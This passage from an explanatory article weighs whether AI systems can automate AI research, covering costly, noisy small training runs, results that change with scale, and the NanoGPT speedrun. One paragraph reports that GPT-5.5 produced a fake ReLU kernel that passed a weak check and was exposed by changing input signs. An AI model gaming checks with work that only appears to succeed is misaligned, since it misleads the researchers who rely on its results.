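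Research on training methods has no such test. Patel and Han used up to 10¹⁹ operations for each of their small training runs, about 17 trillion times as many as the check on a 4×4 scheme. A run of that size would take an H100 about seven hours at 40% utilisation, yet it would be about 420,000 times smaller than the training run of the 32-billion-parameter K2 model. The results are also noisy. Because the training data varied, Patel and Han couldn't compare their models by loss and had to use benchmark scores, repeating runs to reduce the effect of chance.

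Small experiments can also be misleading about large models. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with older networks at two performance levels, and the transformers' advantage was nearly four times as large at the higher level. An AI system that searches with small experiments could miss ideas that help only at scale, or pursue ideas that stop working there.

The NanoGPT speedrun lies in between. It tests real training methods, and its result is easy to score. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* summarises reasons for caution about using it to judge AI research ability. Models may have seen the winning ideas in their training data, the public record leaves out failed attempts, and a model with 124 million parameters may behave quite differently from a frontier model.

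A weak test is also easier to cheat. Researchers could expose GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel just by changing the signs of the inputs, but they might need a run costing millions of dollars to expose a training method that only appears to work.

Automated research remains possible. AI systems could learn to predict large results from small experiments, as human researchers do, and pretraining loss at least gives them a measure that a program can calculate. But they would need good judgement about which expensive experiments to run, and searches for multiplication schemes barely test that. OpenAI's data show little of this judgement so far. In the September edition, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports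 that OpenAI's position in November was that "humans are still central to AI development".
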